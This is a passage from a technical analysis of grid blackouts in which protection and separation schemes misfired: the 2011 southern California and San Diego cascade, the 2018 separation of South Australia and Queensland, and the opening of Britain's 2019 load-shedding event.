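| 15:28:16 | Two transformers at Coachella Valley trip within a second | 6,600, then 6,700 |
| 15:32:10 | Ramon transformer trips, and voltage collapses in northern IID | Up to 7,800, then 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 | Gila transformers trip | 7,400 |
| 15:36:40 to 15:37:41 | Yucca and Pilot Knob transformers and a power plant at Yuma trip | 7,800 |
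| 15:37:55 | El Centro–Pilot Knob line opens | 8,400 |
| 15:37:58 | S Line RAS trips generators at La Rosita | 9,500 |
| 15:38:02 | S Line RAS opens the S Line | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | SONGS scheme opens Path 44 | 0 |

The flow on Path 44 rose by 84 per cent as soon as the first line opened. About 12 per cent of the lost line's power went through IID's 92 kV network, which pushed the Coachella Valley transformers to 130 per cent of their normal rating. IID had set their relays to trip at 127 per cent, to protect expensive equipment that is hard to replace. Both transformers tripped within 40 seconds. A NERC guideline for larger transformers would have put the setting at 150 per cent or more, above the initial overload.

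The Ramon transformer stayed in service four minutes longer because its relay was mistakenly set to trip at 207 per cent instead of the 120 per cent IID intended. IID corrected the setting after the blackout, but the investigators objected that this made a similar cascade more likely because it left operators even less time to respond.

When Ramon failed, voltage in northern IID collapsed and 444 MW of customer load tripped. The rest of the middle corridor then disconnected in stages, ending with the line from Pilot Knob to El Centro, which a distance relay opened under heavy load. The whole southern part of IID's network now depended on one connection, the S Line, and the power for it had to come through Path 44.

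### The S Line scheme

The S Line runs from the Imperial Valley substation, which IID owns jointly with San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), to IID's substation at El Centro. When engineers installed the S Line RAS, El Centro had only one transformer to carry power from the line into IID's network, and new generators near Imperial Valley could have overloaded it. The scheme also guarded IID against the loss of two lines at Miguel, a substation near San Diego. By 2011 El Centro had a second transformer and changes at Miguel had dealt with the other risk, but IID kept the scheme to protect a different transformer at El Centro, which linked its 161 kV and 92 kV lines.

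The scheme had two stages. If more than 269 MW flowed north towards El Centro, it tripped generators at La Rosita that fed the Imperial Valley substation. If the flow exceeded 289 MW, it opened the S Line. The first stage normally makes sense because, when IID has several sources of supply, reducing generation at Imperial Valley causes less power to flow north from there and more to arrive by other routes.

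By 15:37:58 the S Line was the only remaining route into southern IID. The flow on it therefore depended on how much power customers there used, and tripping generators behind it could not relieve it. The replacement power came from further away, through Path 44. The scheme removed 432 MW of generation, about 1,080 amperes at 230 kV, and the current on Path 44 rose by about 1,100 amperes. Four seconds later the scheme's second stage opened the S Line anyway, and southern IID lost power.

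The scheme was protecting a transformer loaded to 38 per cent of its normal rating, whose own relay would not have tripped it below 178 per cent. The scheme used the flow on the S Line as a proxy for the load on that transformer, but El Centro's newer transformer, which gave power another way into the 92 kV network, had probably weakened the relationship between the two. IID had supplied the settings to SDG&E without studying how they fitted with IID's own transformer protection. This was a design mismatch in two respects, because the transformer was not overloaded and the scheme's action could not have reduced an overload there.

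The investigators simulated what would have happened if the scheme had done less.

| Action by the S Line RAS | Current on Path 44 afterwards | SONGS scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Trips the generators, then the line (actual event) | 8,700 amperes | Operates |
| Trips only the generators | Above 8,000 | Operates |
| Does nothing | Above 8,000 | Operates |
| Trips only the line | About 7,730 | Probably does not operate |

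So San Diego would not have kept its power just because the scheme had not acted. Southern IID also had to be disconnected while the generators kept running. The scheme did disconnect it, but only after tripping the generators. Even this result rests on a margin of 270 amperes, about 3 per cent of the trigger. The model had matched the recorded flow on Path 44 to within about 1 per cent at two moments early in the event, which makes the result plausible but not certain.

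### The separation at San Onofre

Southern California Edison (SCE), the utility north of San Diego and majority owner of the nuclear plant, owned the separation scheme there. The scheme added up the current on the five lines of Path 44. If the total stayed above 8,000 amperes for long enough, with a shorter delay for higher currents, it opened all five lines, leaving the nuclear plant connected to SCE and cutting off everything to the south. The scheme operated for the first time on 8 September, after the current had been above 8,000 amperes for 26 seconds.

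SCE classified the scheme as a "safety net", a last resort against rare events too severe for ordinary planning. Such schemes sacrifice part of the grid to save the rest. But when the investigators simulated the same afternoon without the separation, the grid stabilized. There were minor overloads around San Onofre, but voltage in San Diego stayed acceptable and SCE had enough reactive power in reserve. If the simulation is right, San Diego and Baja California would have kept their supply, and the rest of the West would have felt little effect.

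Even with every line in service, a false operation of the scheme could have caused a voltage collapse whenever SDG&E's demand was above roughly 3,500 MW. In 2010 demand was that high for 851 hours, about a tenth of the year. The investigators wanted SCE and the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, to check this risk promptly and to consider switching the scheme off in the meantime.

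SCE had not studied the effect on its own nuclear plant either. Both reactors were on the intact side of the split, but their turbines sped up briefly when the lines to the south opened, and control logic shut them down. The shutdowns happened to help the rest of the West, which the separation had left with about 3,400 MW more generation than demand. Losing the two reactors removed 2,300 MW of that surplus.

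### Why load shedding could not save the island

The separation left San Diego, Baja California and the area around Yuma, Arizona, in an island that had just lost some 3,400 MW of imports. Frequency dropped so fast that underfrequency load shedding began in less than a second, and within 1.3 seconds it had disconnected up to 75 per cent of San Diego's demand.

SDG&E shed 3,080 MW, the Mexican utility CFE 512 MW and APS 209 MW, for a total of 3,801 MW. That should have been nearly enough, but generators were disconnecting at the same time. Four milliseconds after CFE had finished shedding its 512 MW, its power stations began to trip, and within about half a second the island had lost another 589 MW of supply. By these figures, the shortage grew to 3,989 MW, nearly 200 MW more than the relays had shed. This balance is rough, since demand also changes with voltage and frequency, but it fits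 the recordings, which show frequency stalling briefly at about 57.2 Hz instead of recovering.

The frequency was too low for several of San Diego's generators, whose protection was set to disconnect them if it fell to thresholds of 57.3 Hz or higher. As 570 MW of generation tripped there, other relays opened the ties to Mexico and Yuma, and the island split in three. Frequency fell below 57 Hz, the threshold for disconnecting most of the remaining generators. By 15:38:38, 17 seconds after the separation, all three parts had lost power.

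CFE's load shedding had in effect achieved nothing, because CFE lost more generation than demand. Its imports from San Diego rose from about 440 MW to 520 MW while it was disconnecting its own customers. CFE told the investigators that it had designed the programme for a larger island covering the southern part of the western grid. Nobody had designed a load-shedding programme for the island that the SONGS scheme would create.

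The investigators' model matched the real event closely until the separation, then diverged. In simulations using the West's standard data, the nuclear units stayed online and load shedding kept the island running. SDG&E's own analysis that December wrongly showed the same outcome. To reproduce the collapse, the investigators had to enter the recorded load shedding and add about 1,600 MW of generator trips missing from the standard model. This is good evidence that the trips caused the collapse, but it does not show that the improved model would have predicted them. Planners using the standard data in 2010 would have had little reason to doubt that the island could survive.

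### The warning and the trigger that nobody was watching

IID's computers had identified one of the weak points in advance. Many control rooms run a real-time contingency analysis every few minutes, which uses the current state of the grid to calculate what would happen if each major element failed. Forty-four minutes before the first line opened, IID's analysis showed that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would load the other to about 139 per cent of its rating, well past the point where its relay would trip. IID's plan for the day already stated that losing both would trip the Ramon transformer, overload the S Line and cause the S Line RAS to trip generation in Mexico.

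The IID operator never saw the result, though FERC records only that IID did not act on it. The software sounded no alarm and showed no pop-up, and the operator did not have the relevant page open. Starting more local generation at that point would have reduced the load on both transformers and might have prevented the cascade.

Seeing the warning might not have changed anything. The same analysis had given similar results on several days that summer, and IID had never started generators in advance. Its practice was to respond only after one transformer failed. That would have worked on most days, because the second transformer would have lasted long enough for a gas turbine to start. On 8 September the turbines needed about ten minutes to start, but the transformers lasted 38 seconds. The warning also concerned the loss of a transformer, and IID did not know that losing a line in Arizona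 would overload both transformers at once. IID could not monitor that line and did not learn in real time that it had opened. Three seconds after the line opened, the load on the transformers exceeded the range of IID's meters.

A reliability coordinator run by the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC) oversaw the utilities. Its operator noticed the transformers trip but was waiting for APS to restore the 500 kV line, and the coordinator gave no orders during the 11 minutes. APS had mistakenly promised to restore the line within minutes. With the line open, the voltage angle between its ends had widened to about 72 degrees, and a relay blocked it from closing above 60. APS could not measure the angle while the line was dead. Reducing the angle enough to close the line would have required shifting about 1,800 MW of generation from Arizona to southern California.

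Nobody was monitoring the 8,000-ampere trigger. SCE had set it, but the operators at CAISO and WECC had no alarm for it, and no organisation had recognised what would follow if the scheme operated. CAISO had an alarm for Path 44's ordinary limit, 2,500 MW with the southern corridor out, and its operators believed they had 30 minutes to get back below it. They ordered small gas units to start, which would take 10 to 20 minutes. The SONGS trigger corresponded to about 3,100 MW, and operators would have only seconds to respond once the flow reached that level.

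SDG&E estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 MW of customers by hand in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. At 230 kV, 240 MW is roughly 600 amperes, and subtracting that from the final 8,700 amperes leaves about 8,100, still slightly above the trigger. Operators who knew about the trigger might therefore have kept the power on in San Diego, but only by starting several minutes before the current reached that level and shedding somewhat more than 240 MW.

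Better sensors would not have been enough. Mirheydar points out that high-speed measurements could not have warned of the first outage, because a fault caused it and no growing stress preceded it. Such measurements also cannot show that a grid would fail if it lost one more element. Showing that requires a calculation with a model that includes neighbouring grids.

### What the planning studies left out

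A grid operating under the n-1 rule should have withstood the loss of the 500 kV line. The investigators concluded that the grid was not secure that afternoon, although every major path was below its limit, as in July 1996. They thought studies made between 2006 and 2011 should have revealed the problem.

The studies began from a shared computer model of the grid under heavy summer demand, called a base case. It assumed that nearly every generator was running, as owners would normally arrange for the hottest weeks. Demand on 8 September matched the base case well, but the base case had over 1,000 MW more generation in the affected area than was available. It also put the flow on the 500 kV line at 1,118 MW, when it was actually 1,391 MW. In IID's daily studies, which used this model, losing the line did not trip the Coachella Valley transformers. CAISO and WECC knew that the Mexican units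 were out, and CAISO had published the outage on its website, but IID had not put it into its model.

Even a better base case would have helped little without the right list of contingencies. Utilities mostly studied failures on their own systems and relied on experience to choose which outside failures to include. IID did not study the loss of the Hassayampa–North Gila line in its long-term planning. Other utilities ignored IID's transformers because one side operated at 92 kV, below the usual 100 kV threshold for the bulk grid. In the seasonal studies, one regional group examined the 500 kV line and another examined IID's network, but nobody combined their work. In January 2011, a draft report for CFE suggested that failures on the large lines could overload IID's network, but IID did not reconsider how it treated the transformers.

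Some of the studies were also out of date. APS did no next-day studies and relied on a manual it prepared once a year. IID's policy was to run a new study every day, but between April and October it averaged no more than two a week, and on the other days it compared new forecasts with old results. WECC studied the next day for the whole West, but used estimates of power trades that turned out to be inaccurate. When it repeated the study with the actual trades, the model showed the transformers overloading past their trip point.

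Nobody had studied how the schemes interacted, partly because WECC defined a RAS more narrowly than NERC did. NERC's rules required review of any such scheme, but WECC's definition excluded safety nets and schemes of only local importance. WECC had classified the S Line RAS as local, so nobody reviewed it periodically, and it stayed in service after the original reasons for it had gone. SCE believed that a safety net did not need a study and never submitted the SONGS scheme to WECC's review committee. WECC widened its definition on 1 October 2011, three weeks after the blackout.

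A joint study would have needed to cover the relays as well as the two schemes. The relay settings at Coachella Valley and Ramon determined whether IID would depend on the S Line. The S Line RAS then determined how much generation was left near San Diego, which affected whether the current at San Onofre passed 8,000 amperes. IID had worked out the sequence as far as the tripping of generation in Mexico, and SCE knew the 8,000-ampere setting at San Onofre.

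### WECC's response

WECC and the investigators disagreed most clearly over whether the West had any operating limits whose violation could lead to cascading outages across a wide area. NERC's rules require coordinators to identify such limits and to correct any violation within 30 minutes. WECC recognised none. In a February 2012 presentation, it said that operators ran the grid only in studied conditions, so such limits could arise only after unanticipated failures. The investigators replied that a single, ordinary failure had caused a cascade within seconds while every path was within its approved rating. Their argument is hard to answer, because operators cannot tell that they have left the studied conditions if the studies omit what has changed. WECC's revised method, due to take effect that June, accepted that such limits might exist.

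The dispute over the other findings was mostly about speed. Gerry Cauley, NERC's president, wrote to WECC in July 2012 with eight broader concerns and asked for a detailed account of its near-term remedies. WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response* does not contest the investigators' 27 recommendations. It lists 51 activities with deadlines from 2011 to 2015, and defends the longer ones by arguing that haste should not compromise sound engineering. That argument is reasonable for rebuilding models that cover half a continent, but weaker for a separation scheme that, for a tenth of the year, could black out San Diego by accident.

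According to WECC (2013), the work by February 2013 included better modelling of RAS and other protection, and guidelines on sharing data and setting relays. WECC also agreed to spend $13 million on reliability improvements. GridSME's *Reliability Coordination in Western Interconnection* (2018), a consultancy's paper on who should oversee the western grid, cites this sum as evidence that formal certification is a weak guarantee, since WECC was a certified coordinator on the day of the blackout.

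## Australia, August 2018: a separation scheme set off by a distant fault

On 25 August 2018, a scheme in the Australian state of Victoria cut South Australia off from the rest of the eastern grid because lightning had hit a transmission tower in Queensland, more than 1,000 km away. The scheme was designed to act when nearby lines opened, but those lines were in service. When Queensland disconnected from the grid, power stations and a large battery in South Australia raised their output to support the other states. The extra power crossing the border produced the same readings as a local line failure. The schemes that spread the southern California blackout, by contrast, had reacted to real line failures in their own region.

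AEMO, which operates both the grid and the electricity market, investigated the event using high-speed recordings from power stations and substations. Its main account is the final report, *Queensland and South Australia system separation on 25 August 2018* (2019).

### The failure the designers had in mind

South Australia had one alternating-current link to the other states, through the Heywood substation in western Victoria. Two 275 kV lines from South Australia end at transformers there, and 500 kV lines continue east to the Moorabool substation. An aluminium smelter at Portland draws power from the 500 kV side. At about 500 MW, it was the largest load on the grid that a single failure could disconnect.

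If the 500 kV lines to Moorabool opened, South Australia would become an island with the smelter still attached. The state's power stations, wind farms and large solar farms were producing about 1,030 MW on the afternoon of the event, so the smelter alone would have needed nearly half of their output. The Emergency APD Portland Tripping (EAPT) scheme, named after Alcoa Portland Aluminium, is meant to stop the island's frequency from collapsing. It disconnects South Australia from the 500 kV network at Heywood, which cuts off the smelter's supply. AEMO's preliminary report, *Queensland and South Australia system separation on 25 August 2018* (2018), describes this action as pre-emptive.

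An event on 1 December 2016 had shown that the danger was real. According to AER, the Australian energy regulator, maintenance had left only one line in service between South Australia and Victoria, and a fault tripped it just after midnight. Even though the smelter also lost supply, underfrequency load shedding had to disconnect about 190 MW of demand in South Australia to restore the frequency.

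The EAPT scheme operates when three conditions hold at the same time.

| Condition | Why it would hold if the 500 kV lines had opened |
|---|---|
| Flow from Moorabool towards Heywood suddenly falls by more than 280 MW | The open lines carry nothing |
| Flow from South Australia through the Heywood transformers suddenly rises by more than 200 MW | South Australia has to supply the smelter alone |
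| Frequency on either line from South Australia is below 49.7 Hz | The new island has too little generation |

The scheme also has an alternative trigger for a severe fall in voltage, which played no part on 25 August. If the flow from Moorabool drops by more than 280 MW and the voltage at both 500 kV busbars (the conductors that join a substation's lines) stays below 80 per cent of normal for more than 400 milliseconds, the scheme operates whatever the frequency.

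Neither trigger checks whether a line has opened. In NERC's terms the scheme is parameter-based, and it takes all its readings around one place.

### Lightning in Queensland

At 13:11 that Saturday, Queensland was sending 857 MW to New South Wales over two 330 kV circuits that shared towers. AEMO did not treat the loss of both circuits as a single contingency, because it had no evidence that lightning was likely to trip both at once. The lightning strike that followed was so isolated that two detection networks initially filtered it out as a probable false reading.

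The lightning caused a fault on one phase (one of the three conductors) of each circuit. Relays opened the two faulty phases and left four of the six in service, too few to carry the power stably. About a second later, equipment at the New South Wales end re-energised the open phases. The equipment at the Queensland end would reconnect them only if frequency, voltage and angle matched closely on both sides, and by then the two sides had drifted too far apart. Distance relays opened both circuits completely a second after that.

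AEMO judged that this protection, too, had worked as designed in circumstances the design did not cover. The owners have since shortened the delay and removed the matching check. They advised AEMO that the new logic would work for transfers of up to 850 MW, slightly less than the circuits were carrying that day. AEMO verified this advice and now limits the flow to that level when lightning is near.

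| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:11:39.2 | Lightning causes a fault on both circuits |
| 13:11:41.2 | Both circuits open completely, and Queensland separates |
| 13:11:45.9 | Tasmania's frequency reaches 48.8 Hz, and a scheme there disconnects 81 MW of industrial load |
| 13:11:46.8 | The EAPT scheme opens the link at Heywood, and South Australia separates |
| 13:11:47.6 to 13:11:48.1 | Underfrequency load shedding disconnects 997 MW in Victoria and New South Wales |
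| 13:11:48.1 | Frequency in those two states reaches its minimum, 48.95 Hz |

Tasmania lost load first because Basslink, the direct-current cable from Tasmania to Victoria, automatically raised its flow from about 500 MW to 630 MW to support the mainland. This left Tasmania short of power, and its frequency fell until a scheme disconnected customers who had agreed to this by contract. Basslink and the Tasmanian scheme both worked as their owners intended.

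### How South Australia's help met every condition

Frequency in South Australia fell together with that in Victoria and New South Wales. Just before the link opened, it was about 49.14 Hz, well below the 49.7 Hz setting. The entire mainland south of Queensland was short of power, and South Australia was exporting. In a local separation, low frequency would have meant that South Australia itself was short.

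Power flow from South Australia rose from 165 MW when Queensland's lines tripped to 430 MW when the scheme operated. This 265 MW rise exceeded the 200 MW threshold. Part of the rise came from generators and the battery responding steadily to the falling frequency. The rest came from a swing with a period of about two seconds, in which South Australia's generators sped up and slowed down as a group against those in other states.

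If the smelter's demand stayed constant, each extra megawatt from South Australia replaced one from the east, so the rise in flow from South Australia reduced the flow from Moorabool. By this simple estimate, the flow from Moorabool fell by 265 MW, 15 MW too little to trigger the scheme. But the estimate uses readings from two instants while the flow was swinging, and small changes in local demand or generation would also affect it. AEMO verified at the time that the scheme's criteria had been met.

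All three readings could therefore be correct and in agreement even if no local line had opened. Requiring several conditions did not prevent the wrong operation, because the loss of Queensland produced all three.

South Australia also supplied far more than its share of the response. AEMO estimated that, before load shedding began, generators in Victoria and New South Wales contributed about 470 MW, Basslink 130 MW and contracted reductions in demand 40 MW. South Australia's 265 MW brought the total to about 905 MW, so the state provided nearly 30 per cent of the response with roughly a tenth of the generating capacity. The 265 MW includes some of the swing, so the state's true share of the steady response may have been lower.

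The reserve market had contributed to this imbalance. AEMO pays some generators and large users to respond within six seconds of a fall in frequency, and it had bought 482 MW of this service across the grid for that five-minute period. It bought reserves wherever they were cheapest, which put 123 MW of them in South Australia. If the shortage lay in another state, almost all of that power had to pass through Heywood, because South Australia's only other link, a direct-current cable, did not respond to frequency. AEMO's purchases had therefore set up in advance a change in flow equal to more than 60 per cent of the scheme's 200 MW threshold.

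### The battery's part

The Hornsdale battery in South Australia could supply up to 100 MW. It increased its output by 100 MW for each hertz that frequency fell below 50 Hz. The increase would be 30 MW at 49.7 Hz, or 15 per cent of the 200 MW threshold, and 86 MW at 49.14 Hz, or 43 per cent. The battery had been charging at 38 MW, so an 86 MW change would have taken it to supplying 48 MW.

Subtracting those 86 MW from the recorded rise of 265 MW leaves 179 MW, which is below the threshold. The scheme may therefore not have operated without the battery, but the subtraction doesn't prove it. Without the battery, frequency would have fallen slightly faster and other generators would have responded more. A larger swing in the generators' output could also have briefly pushed the flow past 200 MW. AEMO says only that the battery contributed to the scheme's operation.

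The battery responded as its owner and AEMO wanted. Its speed helped slow the fall in frequency, and after the separation it switched back to charging within moments, which limited the frequency rise in South Australia. A slower battery would have helped less both times, but it would also have been less likely to set off the scheme. AEMO warned that larger and faster battery responses would make another such separation more likely.

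*Lessons for New Zealand from a 25 August 2018 event* (2019), a paper for New Zealand's Security and Reliability Council, an advisory body, includes a review by Transpower, the country's grid operator. After talking to a senior member of AEMO's investigation, Transpower concluded that the scheme's designers had not considered the oscillations or the rapid response from Hornsdale.

Raising the thresholds would not have been an easy remedy, because the false signal was about 80 per cent as large as the one a real separation would have produced. If the lines to Moorabool had opened that afternoon, with the smelter using 500 MW and South Australia already sending 165 MW, South Australia would have had to supply another 335 MW, and the flow from Moorabool would have fallen by about the same amount. Thresholds high enough to exclude the false signal would have left little margin for detecting a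 real separation, and would have missed one when the smelter was using less power or South Australia was exporting more.

### South Australia separated, and load shed elsewhere

South Australia was exporting when the scheme disconnected it, so it was left with too much generation. Its frequency, which had been falling, rose from 49.14 Hz to 50.46 Hz, at up to 0.65 Hz a second. Four wind farms shut down because incorrect protection settings reacted to the rapid fall and rise. Transpower reported that manufacturers had updated these settings remotely without telling the wind farms' owners or AEMO. The wind was light, so little generation was lost, and the loss happened to reduce the surplus.

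Victoria and New South Wales lost both the power South Australia had been exporting before the lightning and the extra power it had added since. Frequency fell below 49 Hz within a second, and relays in the two states disconnected 997 MW of load. Of this, 904 MW was at aluminium smelters, including 282 MW at Portland, and the other 93 MW was from other customers in New South Wales. The preliminary report estimated that about 95,000 homes and businesses were affected, but its estimate of the lost load was higher than the final report's. The load shedding worked well, and frequency recovered to about 49.9 Hz.

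It is less certain that the EAPT scheme caused the load shedding. When South Australia separated, frequency was already at 49.14 Hz and had been falling at roughly 0.12 Hz a second. At that rate it would have reached 49 Hz in a little over a second, instead of the 0.8 seconds it took. The two states might have lost load even if the link had stayed closed, although generators could have stopped the fall in time. The scheme clearly made the shortage worse by removing 430 MW of supply.

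Simulation might have settled the question, as it did for parts of the 2011 blackout. But only one of the large rotating generators running in Victoria and New South Wales had a usable model of how it responds to frequency, and AEMO could not reproduce the event there. In Queensland, where AEMO had more models, the simulated frequency looked about right only because errors for individual generators cancelled out.

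### Instructions for a grid that was no longer whole

Within eight seconds of the lightning strike, the mainland grid had split into three parts, each with its own frequency. AEMO's central control systems continued to treat it as a single grid for several minutes.

Automatic generation control sends signals to selected generators to correct the frequency over tens of seconds or minutes. At the time, it used a single frequency measurement for the whole mainland, taken in New South Wales. After the separations that frequency was low, so the system kept signalling generators in Queensland and South Australia to produce more. In Queensland, frequency had risen to 50.9 Hz and then settled at about 50.6 Hz, and the extra output pushed it up again. The same happened on a smaller scale in South Australia.

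AEMO's staff had to set up a separate control area for each island by hand and assign it a suitable frequency measurement. They finished South Australia's at 13:18:31, about seven minutes after it separated, and Queensland's at 13:19:37, about eight minutes after it separated. AEMO allows up to 15 minutes for the work.

A separate dispatch program calculates how much each power station should produce in every five-minute interval. For the interval ending at 13:20, it scheduled exports of 318 MW from Queensland and 164 MW from South Australia over lines that were disconnected. It therefore assigned both states more generation than they could use. Operators entered limits of zero on those lines at 13:16, but the program did not apply them until the interval ending at 13:25.

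Many power stations followed these instructions closely, as market rules required. One unit at Millmerran in Queensland was producing 434 MW at 13:15, against a target of 432 MW, even though it had just experienced frequencies between 50.7 and 50.9 Hz. Reducing output would have helped the grid. AEMO told Transpower that past rulings by the regulator had discouraged this by penalising generators for departing from their targets when grid conditions changed.

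Queensland's frequency stayed above 50.5 Hz for 608 seconds, eight seconds longer than the standard allowed. Some solar equipment tripped at 600 seconds, the minimum time it had to stay connected at such a frequency, which helped lower the frequency. AEMO noted the risk that many solar farms, with nearly identical settings, could all trip at once. Operators reconnected South Australia after 24 minutes. Reconnecting Queensland took 68 minutes, partly because its frequency varied too much to match the frequency on the other side.

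### What had changed since 2008

Queensland had last separated from the other states on 28 February 2008. It was exporting more power then than in 2018, but the rest of the grid did not shed any load.

| | February 2008 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply lost from Queensland | 1,091 MW | 870 MW |
| Highest frequency in Queensland | 50.62 Hz | 50.9 Hz |
| Lowest frequency in New South Wales | 49.55 Hz | 48.95 Hz |
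| Other states separated | None | South Australia |
| Underfrequency load shedding in Victoria and New South Wales | None | 997 MW |

The central control systems did not cause the difference, because they sent the same counterproductive instructions in 2008 and act too slowly to have affected the first seven seconds.

AEMO blamed a decline in generators' automatic response to frequency. Since the late 1990s, the market had paid some generators to respond but had not required the others to. Many owners had therefore limited their equipment's response or set the equipment to respond only to large deviations. For example, two units at the Stanwell power station in Queensland had the same output before the event and experienced the same rise in frequency, but one reduced its output much more than the other. The less responsive unit had newer controls, which allowed its owner to limit the response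 to the amount the market had bought.

The measurements support this explanation. Generators in Victoria and New South Wales raised their output by about 4 per cent of their running capacity while frequency fell by 2 per cent. Many countries require settings that would change output by 40 per cent or more for the same fall, if the generators have spare capacity. Many Australian units had none, and all but one of the large units running in Victoria were already at the maximum they had offered to the market.

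The two events also differed in ways that weaken the comparison. The first happened before six in the morning in summer, and the second in the early afternoon in winter, when rooftop solar was generating about 3,100 MW. Some rooftop systems in Victoria and New South Wales disconnected, which removed an estimated 190 MW when the two states needed more power. The comparison is good evidence that the grid had become less able to absorb such a loss, but it cannot be used to determine how much each cause contributed.

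The minimum frequency in 2008 was below the EAPT scheme's 49.7 Hz setting. With the same settings, only the two flow conditions would have prevented the scheme from operating that day. In 2018, a deeper fall in frequency, a fast battery and reserves concentrated in South Australia made a large change in flow much more likely.

### The later history of the scheme

AEMO concluded that the EAPT scheme "operated as designed, although the design did not cater for this event", which makes the separation at Heywood a clear design mismatch. AEMO reached the same conclusion about the protection on the Queensland lines, but the owners had already changed that protection by the time the final report came out in January 2019. AEMO recommended reviewing the EAPT scheme to identify improvements by July 2019, and planned to finish checking similar schemes on other interstate links by early 2020.

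AEMO's *General Power System Risk Review* (2023) lists the unfinished recommendations from this event, along with some completed since 2022. The EAPT review is not on the list, so AEMO had probably closed it by 2022. The list does not show whether the review led to changes in the scheme's settings or logic.

South Australia separated from Victoria again on 16 November 2019 (AEMO, *Non-Credible Separation Event South Australia*, 2019) and on 31 January 2020 (AEMO, *Victoria and South Australia Separation Event on 31 January 2020*, 2020). Neither separation is by itself evidence that the scheme repeated its mistake. In January 2020, faults on transmission lines disturbed the voltage, and the Portland smelter's production lines tripped in response.

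AEMO has documented changes to the surrounding grid more fully. In August 2019 it proposed making automatic frequency response mandatory, and interim requirements followed in June 2020. By 2023 it reported a material improvement in frequency control, which should make a distant loss less likely to pull frequency below 49.7 Hz. But the change in flow at Heywood also depends on South Australia's share of the total response, which stronger response everywhere may not reduce.

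A newer South Australian scheme uses measurements that could have distinguished the two situations. It compares the state's voltage angle and frequency with those at distant points on the interconnected grid, according to *Smart Grid*, an article in the grid-protection trade magazine PAC World. On 25 August, frequency in South Australia closely followed that in Victoria and New South Wales until the link at Heywood opened, and such a comparison would have shown this. But the newer scheme depends on communications between distant sites, whereas the EAPT scheme can work from readings taken around Heywood.

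The event prompted other operators to check their own schemes. Transpower, for example, decided to review how it maintained its 35 special protection schemes as grid conditions changed. AEMO's *2018 Power System Frequency Risk Review* (2018) had already recommended amending a scheme in Queensland because new power stations would soon increase the flows it had to handle.

AEMO has since made such checks routine. Its *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) describes an annual review that covers how existing emergency frequency control schemes perform. AEMO's earlier *Power System Frequency Risk Review* (2022) listed the growing number and complexity of special protection schemes among the influences on the grid's resilience, including the chance that one scheme's operation would set off another. Its simulations also showed that the 2018 sequence could happen in reverse, with the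 loss of the link at Heywood making the connection to Queensland unstable and separating both South Australia and Queensland from the rest of the grid.

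## Great Britain, August 2019: small generators and trains that shut themselves down

At 16:52 on Friday 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Seventy-six seconds later, underfrequency load shedding disconnected about 1.15 million customers. Misleading signals disconnected small generators at many sites, each too small to affect the grid much by itself, whereas in Australia a year earlier a misleading signal had set off one scheme at one substation. The low frequency also stopped a fleet of commuter trains, and some could not move again until a technician arrived, long after the grid had recovered.

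The main accounts are the grid operator's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (National Grid ESO, 2019), the energy regulator's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (Ofgem, 2020), and *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (Energy Emergencies Executive Committee, 2020), from a joint body of government, regulator and industry. *What happened on August 9th* (Bell, 2020) calls the event Britain's biggest electricity disturbance in many years, comparable with those of 2003 and 2008.

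### From the lightning strike to load shedding

The afternoon was ordinary for summer, with scattered storms. Demand was about 29,000 MW, and wind supplied roughly 30 per cent of generation. The operator held enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 1,000 MW, the largest it expected from any single failure. National Grid Electricity Transmission, which owns the line, found that its relays had cleared the fault correctly in 74 milliseconds. The line was back in service 20 seconds later.

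The running total below uses the lower estimate where there is a range.

| Time | Event | Generation lost (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:52:33 | Small generators trip on a jump in voltage angle | 150 | 150 |
| 16:52:33 | Hornsea offshore wind farm cuts its output | 737 | 887 |
| 16:52:34 | Steam turbine at Little Barford power station trips | 244 | 1,131 |
| 16:52:34 | Small generators trip on fast-changing frequency | 350–430 | 1,481 |
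| 16:52:58 | Reserves halt the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz | | |
| From about 16:53:10 | Output drifts down for unknown reasons | 100 | 1,581 |
| 16:53:31 | First gas turbine at Little Barford trips | 210 | 1,791 |
| About 16:53:40 | Small generators trip at 49 Hz | 200 (net) | 1,991 |
| 16:53:49 | Frequency passes 48.8 Hz, and load shedding operates | 581 | 2,572 |
| 16:53:58 | Staff stop the second gas turbine | 187 | 2,759 |
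| 16:57:15 | Frequency returns to 50 Hz | | |

Neither large plant should have failed, because British rules require big generators to stay connected through a fault this short. Hornsea was still under construction. Its controls first supplied reactive power to support the voltage, as intended, but then began alternating between supplying and absorbing it. According to Ørsted, the wind farm's operator, the absorption reached about 560 MVAR and pulled the voltage on the offshore cables down from 34 kV to 20 kV. The turbines needed more current to deliver the same power at the lower voltage, and overcurrent protection shut most of them down in about a tenth of a second. The controls had also oscillated ten minutes earlier, but nothing tripped. Ørsted had already planned a software update for the following week. It installed the update the day after the failure instead, and this fixed the problem.

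At Little Barford, a gas-fired station, readings from three independent speed sensors on the steam turbine differed by more than the control system allowed, so the system shut the turbine down. Investigators never established why the readings differed. Steam pressure then rose in the bypass pipes until one gas turbine tripped automatically and staff stopped the other.

National Grid ESO gives a lower total of 1,878 MW because it counts only the large plants and the small generators that tripped in the first second. Including later losses, small generators lost about 1,380 MW, almost the same as Hornsea and Little Barford combined. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee estimates the loss from small generators at 1,300 to 1,500 MW.

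All the figures for small generators are estimates. In the first second, the load on the transformers that feed local networks rose by about 500 MW. National Grid ESO used its own studies to attribute 150 MW of this to the jump in voltage angle, and attributed the rest to the fast change in frequency. The distribution companies, which run the local networks, could account for only 462 MW across the whole event, and most of them record generation only every half hour.

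### Loss-of-mains protection

Solar farms, small wind farms and combined heat and power plants usually connect to a local network. If a breaker opens between that network and the rest of the grid, these generators may keep supplying nearby customers as a small island. This is dangerous because repair crews may think the wires are dead and the island may be out of step with the grid when the breaker closes again. Loss-of-mains protection shuts a generator down when it detects an island.

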